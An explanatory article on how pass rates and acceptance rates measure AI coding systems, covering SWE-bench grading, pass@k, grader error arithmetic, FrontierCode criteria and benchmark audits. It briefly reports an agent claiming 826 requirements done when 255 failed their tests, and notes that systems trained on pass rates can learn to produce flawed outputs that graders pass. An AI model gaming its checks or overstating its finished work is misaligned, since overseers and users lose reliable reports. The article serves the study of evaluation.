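# When Pass Rates and Acceptance Rates Measure the Quality of AI Systems

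## What pass rates and acceptance rates measure

A pass rate is the share of attempts that a fixed grader, such as a set of software tests, marks as successful. An acceptance rate is the share of outputs that a person or an institution chooses to use, approve, merge or publish. AI developers quote both as evidence that a system is good. Both are fractions, so a reader first needs to know what the numerator and denominator include.

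OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that the leading AI models' pass rate on 731 public programming tasks from a collection named SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is a typical pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model's code passed every test. The number of tasks passed rose from roughly 170 to 587.

Suppose a code editor shows programmers 1,000 AI suggestions in a day, and they press the key to insert 300 of them. The acceptance rate is 30%, whether or not they delete the code ten minutes later. The company could also raise the rate to 37.5% without improving anything, by excluding 200 suggestions that the programmers ignored as they kept typing.

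Someone who reads a rate such as "80.3%" or "30%" usually wants to know about a real-world result, called the target outcome, such as whether the code works or whether it saved anybody time. A grader is whatever marks each output as a pass or a fail, and the rate is informative only to the extent that the grader's verdicts match the target outcome.

### Four kinds of grader

Tests are the most common way to grade code. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example. A function in SymPy, an algebra library for Python, crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test that came with the fix calls the function on the same expression and checks that it returns the correct algebra. Tests like this take little compute and rarely give a different result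 when rerun on the same code, but they check only what their author thought to include.

Outside programming, the nearest equivalent is comparing a model's answer with a stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

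A judge model is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems, usually by following written instructions. It can grade outputs that can't be compared with a stored answer, such as a summary or a customer-service conversation. It also makes mistakes, including errors in arithmetic. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings.

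Users grade a product as they work by accepting or ignoring its suggestions. They decide in seconds, based on what they can see at that moment, and most don't know they are grading it.

In software, reviewers usually judge pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project whose code is on a shared site such as GitHub. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposed change and may merge it, making it part of the project. The share of pull requests that maintainers merge is an acceptance rate.

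An acceptance rate can depend as much on the rule for combining reviewers' opinions as on the opinions themselves. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 programming tasks for fairness. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious problem. 31.7% of the tasks passed. A majority vote among the same developers would have kept at least as many, and OpenAI described its filter as probably overzealous.

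Reviewers can also judge models much more harshly than a benchmark would suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How SWE-bench grades a code change

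Much of the evidence on pass rates comes from the SWE-bench benchmark and others derived from it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. It then split each change into its test code and the rest, which it calls the gold patch. A patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove.

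Next they installed the project as it stood before the change, added the new tests and ran them. They applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. Comparing the two runs gave them two useful groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass after the human repair, so they check whether a change resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both times, so they check whether a change breaks something that used to work.

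Jimenez and colleagues removed every task that lacked a fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and produces a patch. The grading program restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the score is zero. Otherwise the task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The pass rate is the percentage of tasks resolved.

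There is no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the same rule, giving the same score to a partial repair, a repair that breaks an old feature and a failure to produce any usable patch. Jimenez and colleagues do name some of these outcomes separately, calling a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else "Breaking Resolved" and a patch with no effect a "No-Op". A maintainer would probably value the two very differently, but both count as zero in the headline rate.

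Maintainers accepted every gold patch in SWE-bench, but no maintainer looks at the model's patch. "Resolved" means that the tests that accompanied the accepted patch also pass with the model's patch. It doesn't measure whether the model's code is readable or fits the way the rest of the project works.

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 tasks that passed OpenAI's screening. Under the same grading rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% before the screening and 33.2% after it. Some of that rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that reject correct repairs and models that had seen solutions in training. A later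 audit found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two groups of tests but has harder tasks. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept private to check later whether systems have overfitted to the public ones, and 276 come from startups' private code.

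The model also gets more help. People rewrite each issue as a clear problem statement and add a list of requirements, which they derive partly from the tests. When the tests call a function by name, the task description gives that name, because otherwise a correct solution could fail for using a different one. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the rate therefore measures how well a model carries out a change specified in detail, not how well it works out what a vague request means. A company whose engineers write one-line bug reports has less reason to expect the published rate on its own code.

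Pass rates depend considerably on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from startups. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines. A model that solved 400 of those 484 would score 82.6% there, and 80% on the full set if it failed the other 16.

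A pass rate also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that finds relevant files for it or lets it run commands and try again. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI. It is safer to attribute a pass rate to the combination of model, scaffold, tasks and tests than to the model alone.

### One attempt or several

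Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves with one attempt at each. Deng and colleagues report this as their resolve rate. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose that each attempt at a task passes with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is:

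pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.2 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so pass@10 also depends on how p varies across them. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both measures. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

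A high pass@k is useful in practice only if somebody can pick out the good attempt. On a benchmark, hidden tests identify it. A programmer with ten candidate patches and no such tests has to find the good one by reading them. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 can be very wide. A task that a model solves in 3 of 64 runs counts as fully solved under pass@64 but as less than 5% solved under pass@1.

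### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable if the same output gets the same verdict on a second run or from a second reviewer. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, the claim that a model's code passed the tests on 80.3% of a set of tasks needs very little evidence beyond the test logs, but the claim that the model can do 80% of a software engineer's work would need much more.

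Good tests are highly reliable. Deng and colleagues ran the tests on each reference solution several times and dropped the tasks where the results varied. This doesn't establish that the tests are valid, since a test that checks for the wrong thing will do so on every run. Agreement among human reviewers doesn't establish validity either. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses benchmarks in which a language model plays the customer but doesn't behave like a real one. Reviewers may agree perfectly about how an AI agent handled such a customer, but they would be agreeing on what Caban calls "a distorted signal."

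Reliability is still worth measuring, because graders who contradict each other cannot all be measuring the target outcome correctly. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that was corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

Construct validity is the kind of validity that matters when a quality cannot be measured directly. The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with qualities such as personality, and the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their statement that construct validation is needed whenever people read a test as measuring "some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'". Coding ability and helpfulness are both such qualities.

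Branford and Kraft also describe how Wallach and colleagues (2025) brought this tradition to AI, by separating four things that a benchmark score runs together. Applied to SWE-bench, they come out as follows:

- **The background concept** is the loose idea with all its competing meanings, here "being good at software engineering".
- **The systematised concept** is one explicit definition for one purpose, for instance "given a bug report and the existing code, produces a change that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else".
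- **The measurement instrument** is the tasks, the tests and the all-or-nothing rule.
- **The measurement** is the resulting number, such as 80.3%.

On this account, a benchmark's makers have to settle the definition before anyone can validate the instrument, because the instrument is validated against the definition. Separating the two also helps clarify what people disagree about. Two people may argue about whether 80.3% is impressive when one objects to the tests and the other to the definition.

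The review by Bean and colleagues indicates how often researchers do this groundwork. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about every paper.

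They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings or no clear one. The paper's appendix gives slightly different counts, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, so the contested share is best reported as "about half". By either count, more than half of the benchmarks have a contested definition or none. They also found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

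Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader cannot tell from the paper whether one system's two-point lead over another is due to chance.

The review's percentages are imprecise. Two experts independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Still, only a very large error would turn 16% into a majority.

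### How a grader's mistakes enter the rate

An output is good if it achieves the target outcome and bad if it does not. Telling which it is requires a reference judgement, meaning a careful human verdict on the output. We can then count the grader's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with the reference judgements. A false fail is a good output that the grader rejects, and a false pass is a bad output that it passes.

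Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Every pass is either a good output that the grader rightly let through or a bad one that it wrongly let through. The good outputs make up a fraction of the total equal to the true rate, and the grader passes a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The bad outputs make up the rest, 1 − true rate, and the grader passes a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives:

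observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 outputs are good, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%.

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad outputs | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The observed rate of 64% is only four points above the true rate of 60%, even though the grader got 16 outputs wrong, because the ten false passes and six false fails largely cancelled out. An overall rate can be nearly right even when the grader is unreliable on individual outputs.

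With these values, the formula simplifies to 25% + 0.65 × true rate. A system that produced nothing good would still score 25%, and a perfect one would score 90%. Differences between systems also shrink. A second system with a true rate of 70% would score 70.5%, so its real lead of ten points would appear as 6.5 points. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate by solving the formula for it.

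Caban cites a study that found a floor of this kind. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. If doing nothing was never the right response, their true success rate was zero, and the grader's specificity against them was 62%.

The table also shows two quantities that people often confuse. The share of bad outputs that pass is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The share of passes that are bad is 10 out of 64, or about 16%. If the same grader scores a weaker system, with 20 good outputs and 80 bad ones, it passes 18 of the good and 20 of the bad. The share of bad outputs that pass is still 25%, but the share of passes that are bad rises to 20 out of 38, or 53%. A programmer who is about to use a patch because it passed the tests needs to know the share of passes that are bad. That share depends on the system as well as the grader, so the grader's specificity alone is not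 enough to calculate it.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If a wrong patch passes the tests 5% of the time, ten independent wrong patches have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass, and pass@10 would then count the task as solved.

The arithmetic is the same when the grader is a person. For example, a programmer who accepts a plausible suggestion with a bug in it produces a false pass, and a good pull request that lapses because the maintainer lacks time is a false fail.

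Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which outputs a grader evaluates. A test suite may catch nearly all of programmers' careless errors but miss a patch that special-cases the exact test inputs. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less trustworthy once people make it their target. A system trained to raise its pass rate can learn to produce more of the bad outputs that its grader passes, and in that case a specificity estimated before training will be too high.

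## Choosing the claim and the outcome to measure against

People use pass rates to support three kinds of claims. A level claim is that the pass rate is the share of tasks a system does correctly, as in "it does 60% of such tasks". A ranking claim is that system A is better than system B, and a trend claim is about how fast systems are improving. A grader's mistakes affect each claim differently, so evidence for one may not support the others.

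### Levels, rankings and trends

The grader in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%, gives most systems the wrong level. It still ranks them correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. Under that condition, any grader whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100% also ranks systems correctly.

The ranking can be wrong when the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose systems A and B each produce 100 outputs, and 60 of A's and 55 of B's are good. The grader passes 90% of the good outputs from either system, but it passes 30% of B's bad outputs and only 10% of A's because B's look more convincing. A then scores 58%, only two points below its true rate, but B scores 63% and wrongly ranks first.

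Scores can show a trend reliably only if the grader's error rates stay the same over time. Suppose half of the outputs from every new version of a system are good, and the grader always passes 90% of the good ones. If the share of bad outputs that pass rises from 10% to 30%, the score climbs from 50% to 60% although the system hasn't improved.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on a day of office work among simulated colleagues. Its published pass rates may be too high, because its judge model tended to be lenient when it made mistakes. This does not affect the ranking if the judge was equally lenient to every model. But the researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four particular models had failed, and three of those four are among the eleven models in the ranking. This may favour the other eight, even with a perfect judge.

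Changes to a benchmark can also distort trends. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, has reworded about half of its requests since launch and switched from grading one attempt three times to grading three attempts once each. A chart that joined launch scores to current ones would mix progress in the models with changes to the test.

### Who uses the output and what failure costs them

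The target outcome should follow from the decision the rate will inform. If an AI system writes a short script for a biologist who needs to convert one file, "produces the right file today" is an adequate target, because the biologist runs the script once, sees immediately if it fails and loses only a few minutes. If the same system changes a payments library, a mistake could cost strangers money and take months to surface, and the library's maintainers will have to read the code whenever they alter something nearby. A suitable target would include whether, a year later, the code still works and other people can still change it.

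Benchmarks rarely match one group of users closely. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an AI agent inside JetBrains' programming tools, and studied the third of them that had at least three user messages. The engineers asked questions about the code, planned, reviewed and reorganised it, and moved between these activities within a session, whereas most benchmarks built from issues test a single repair per task. The mix of requests differed markedly across three public collections of sessions, so Titov concluded that no single mix is realistic for everyone and that benchmark designers should state which use their benchmark is meant to represent. In a pilot on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, splitting each task into several requests roughly doubled the agent's cost, with no stable change in the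 share of tasks resolved. Someone paying for the agent would want to know about this extra cost, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

Some failures take time to appear, even when tests exist. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of 20 requests on the same project. At the twentieth request, the models passed that request's own tests in 84% to 94% of the chains that reached a final state, but 29% to 55% of those chains also had a failing test from an earlier request or from the original project. A user who checked only the latest request would have approved most of this work.

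There are three main places to look for evidence about whether an output was good:

| | Immediate approval | Expert review | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A programmer accepts a suggestion | A maintainer reads a patch closely | Nobody has to undo or repair the code within a year |
| Cost | Close to nothing | Up to hours of skilled work per output | Low if records exist, but tracing causes is expensive |
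| Delay | Seconds | Hours to weeks | Months to years |
| Main bias | Favours output that looks right at a glance | Reflects the reviewer's taste and knowledge | Covers only output that somebody accepted |

Later results are hard to interpret, even though they seem closest to what people care about. If a patch is rejected, no one can observe whether it would have caused or prevented an outage. If a bug appears after a patch is accepted, several other people may have edited the same file by then, so the cause can be unclear. For most code, careful expert review is probably the best available standard, with later results reserved for cases where a hidden failure would do serious harm.

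### Counting tests, steps or whole assignments

The unit counted can change a result greatly. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. The agent starts with a brief handover note in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The requirements are scattered among those colleagues and the company's records, so the agent has to ask questions and reconcile conflicting answers. Private tests then grade the code, and an assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass.

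These are large jobs. The reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code on average, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, which also gives the results by model:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the rest | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

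The top two even change places depending on the unit, though a difference of one assignment could easily be chance.

The gap between the columns arises partly because an assignment is complete only if every requirement is met. If an assignment had six requirements and an agent had an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it would complete 6% of its assignments. At 79% per requirement, it would complete 24%. Lei and colleagues saw a similar increase in the share of tests passed when they gave two of the models the complete requirements at the start. The share rose by about 16 points for both, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but the share of assignments completed did not change. The extra passes must have been largely on assignments where something else still failed. A customer who pays for finished work would have gained nothing, but an engineer planning to finish the job by hand might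 have gained a lot.

The agents' own reports of what they finished are a poor substitute for either count. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. A language model played the colleagues in the experiment, so the exact figures might differ in a real office.

The share of tests passed also doesn't measure the share of work done. *SWE-Residual* (2026) has agents take over jobs that other agents left unfinished. The 33 jobs it took from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each had only one or two tests still failing. But some tests had already passed before any agent began, and fixing the cause of a single failure could take substantial work.

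In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep building on their own code, Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps but got every step right in only 18.5% of its attempts. The unit clearly affects the ranking too. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the whole task in 17.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, so Fable is the safer choice for someone who will run the agent once. But Gemini solved more of the tasks at least once in four attempts, 27.5% compared with Fable's 24.6%.

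Counting completed procedures can also mislead. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of agents have to follow a set workflow that includes reviews and sign-offs. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished the workflow in 53.2% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error. But Opus resolved the underlying issue in 20.8% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.6%.

Averages hide incomplete work outside software as well. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers everyday digital tasks such as looking things up and comparing options. A run passes only if its overall score is at least 85% and no part falls below a minimum. Only 32.3% of 1,771 runs passed, though average quality scores were often high.

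### FrontierCode's attempt to write down a maintainer's judgement

Ordinary tests leave out much of what maintainers consider before they merge a change. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn what those tests leave out into explicit criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer what the maintainer would want.

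The criteria cover six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Tests, which a language model sometimes adapts to the agent's choice of names |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything that worked? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it build and meet the formatting rules? | Commands that must finish without an error |
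| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | The agent's tests must fail on the old code |
| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a judge model |
| Code quality | Is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | A judge model with written instructions |

The maintainer who writes a task marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. The maintainer would not merge a patch that fails a blocker, and such a patch scores zero. A patch that satisfies every blocker passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Failing a non-blocker, such as a minor style criterion, only lowers the score.

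The pass rate and the average score are easy to confuse. Suppose three of five patches satisfy all the blockers and score 90%, 80% and 70%, while the other two score zero. The pass rate is 60%, but the average score is 48%. The average score can never be higher than the pass rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts the average score, so a result of 50% means that at least half of the model's patches satisfied every blocker.

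A blocker can be demanding. In one task, the agent must add a function called LOG_WARNING() to a C++ project and use it for every warning in the code. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings span several lines, and the criteria require the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through LOG_WARNING() and printed the remaining lines directly to standard error.

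A user would see the same text either way, but Opus's patch fails because it relies on LOG_WARNING() always printing to standard error. If someone later changed the function to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

### Whether style and design count as quality

The argument for counting them is that somebody has to maintain the code. A design like Opus's makes work harder for the next person who changes LOG_WARNING(), and no test of today's behaviour can detect that. Such problems may also compound when agents build on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which measures the structure and wordiness of code as agents repeatedly extend it, finds that quality problems accumulate.

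Critics can reply that much of this is a matter of taste. Two competent maintainers might disagree about whether the split warning should block a merge, and many would fix it themselves in a minute. Scoring the patch zero ranks it no higher than one that crashes the program. The task description also did not specify how to handle multi-line warnings, so the agent failed a rule it had to guess. And because a judge model often grades style, including style in the rate adds the judge's mistakes.

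Each argument is right for a different group of users. The target outcome should include design when people will maintain the code, but design matters little for the biologist's script. A single number can't serve both groups, so a benchmark is more useful if it reports correctness separately from the stricter verdict.

### What happened when the criteria became stricter

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers than its predecessor and draws on 55% more projects. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the description mentions a bug in one part of the code, for instance, the agent may also have to find and fix the same bug in a related part. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

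| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Every score fell although the models were the same. The ranking changed less. The top two kept their places, but SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth.

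Another benchmark supports the idea that the top models' rankings are more stable across benchmarks than their scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also uses criteria meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse to merge, but gives partial credit. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, well ahead of the other five models. The same two models led on SWE-CoWork, where they completed under 8% of the assignments. These results are good evidence that they are the strongest of the models tested on this kind of work, but we can't say what share of real coding tasks Opus 5.5 can do without specifying the tasks and the standard.

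### Cognition's interest and the missing check

Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models, including SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in how FrontierCode ranks them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score on version 1.1, within one point of Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Further down, it shows SWE-2 ahead of Fable on two other benchmarks but far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, by 27.3% to 55.8%. Cognition published this unfavourable result and the later drop to sixth place. But it keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also makes the criteria hard for outsiders to audit. Epoch AI's figures come from Cognition's leaderboard and are not an independent replication.

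Lu and colleagues describe serious efforts to find mistakes. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The paper's main claim about accuracy, which rests on Cognition's own analysis, is less clear. In one place it reports 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another 81% fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks".

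More importantly, they report no comparison with the decisions of maintainers who did not help to write the criteria. Cognition could show a sample of patches, without the scores, to other maintainers of the same projects and ask whether they would merge each one. Comparing their answers with the scores would give the sensitivity and specificity of the criteria. Cognition could also grade the changes that the projects merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own change, partly because Cognition's audits found flaws in the originals. If many of the merged changes fail, the criteria are stricter than the maintainers' practice.

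### The criterion problem

Even that comparison would not be conclusive, because maintainers make mistakes too. They may merge a change because they trust its author, or reject one because they have no time to maintain it. Psychologists face the same difficulty with hiring tests. To find out whether a test works, they compare applicants' scores with a later measure of job performance, called the criterion. A common choice is the supervisor's rating, which can miss important parts of the job and can reflect whether the supervisor likes the person. The criterion problem is that the outcome used to validate a measure is itself an imperfect measure.

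Mistakes that the grader and the criterion share are especially harmful, because the comparison can't reveal them. Suppose 40 of 100 patches are bad, and ten of those have a security hole that both the tests and the reviewers miss. The tests and the reviewers both reject only the other 30. The specificity of the tests appears to be 100%, but it is really 75%. Random mistakes by reviewers tend to make a good grader look worse than it is.

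A criterion can therefore be imperfect, but its mistakes should differ as much as possible from the grader's. A security specialist is a better check on the tests in this example than a second general reviewer. For the same reason, one judge model is a weak check on another trained on similar data.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks with one another

Most AI benchmarks have no trustworthy criterion to be checked against. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few, if any, have been properly validated, so a new benchmark can be compared only with others that may be invalid themselves. They instead look for patterns across many benchmarks at once, using two ideas adapted from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with measures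 of different things.

The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of these are meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

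Capability benchmarks consistently produced similar rankings, and benchmarks for different concepts agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same concept. A "reasoning" ranking was often as similar to a "knowledge" ranking as to another "reasoning" ranking. General ability may explain much of this agreement, and the analysis did not remove its effect. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed weakly or not at all. Some may be faulty, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

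When Desai and colleagues separated the benchmarks that use a judge model from all the others, they also found that a shared grading method strongly predicted similar rankings, while a shared concept did not. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because they use the same kind of grader and share its mistakes.

These results concern rankings only. Halving every score on one benchmark would leave its correlations unchanged, so the method can't show whether the scores themselves are accurate. The study also excluded tasks with several rounds of interaction, so it didn't cover coding agents like those that SWE-CoWork and FrontierCode test.

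One question in BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, is who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

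## Checking the tasks and tests behind a pass rate

An audit of a benchmark can show whether a particular task is fair and whether its tests check the right thing, which comparing benchmarks can't. Auditors read the tasks, run the tests on solutions of known quality and look at how the models passed. OpenAI has audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and several other groups have since checked them in different ways.

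### Six steps of an audit

An auditor who lacks time to check every task can apply these steps to a random sample.

1. Read the task as the solver sees it. The auditor reads only the description and the existing code, then writes down what a correct solution must do. Anyone who reads the reference solution first will tend to find its choices obvious.

2. List what the tests require. For each requirement, the auditor notes whether the description states it, whether a competent programmer would infer it from the code, or whether it is left open. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A date form crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The issue asks only that the crash stop, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A repair that returns the submitted values, as the form already does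 for other invalid dates, fails.

3. Run good alternative solutions. If the reference solution passes, we know only that the tests accept one good solution. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used a harder check when they rewrote unclear task descriptions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text and pass the tests.

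4. Run deliberately incomplete solutions. An empty patch should fail, and so should one that repairs only the example in the issue. One SWE-Bench Pro task asks for a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests check only how the cache handles errors. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

5. Inspect passes as well as failures. A strong model's surprising failure often leads an auditor to an unfair test. Nothing similar draws attention to a false pass, so the auditor also has to read a sample of passing patches and the logs of how the agents produced them.

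6. Look for leaked answers. The solution may be in the task description, the project's stored history, the internet or the model's training data.

Language models now do much of the reading of tasks and tests, but people need to check the problems they flag. Dan and colleagues flagged 200 tasks using two largely automated checks, and engineers found that 45 of them had been flagged wrongly. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. An auditor may call a test unfair only after running it on a concrete alternative solution and seeing that solution fail. Even under this rule, two separate teams of AI agents agreed that 963 of 2,265 tasks had tests that reject good solutions.

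### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the description doesn't give. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description doesn't ask for. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

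One of the 49 tasks involves Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the reference solution happened to create. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated to the whole benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the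 benchmark "Flawed".

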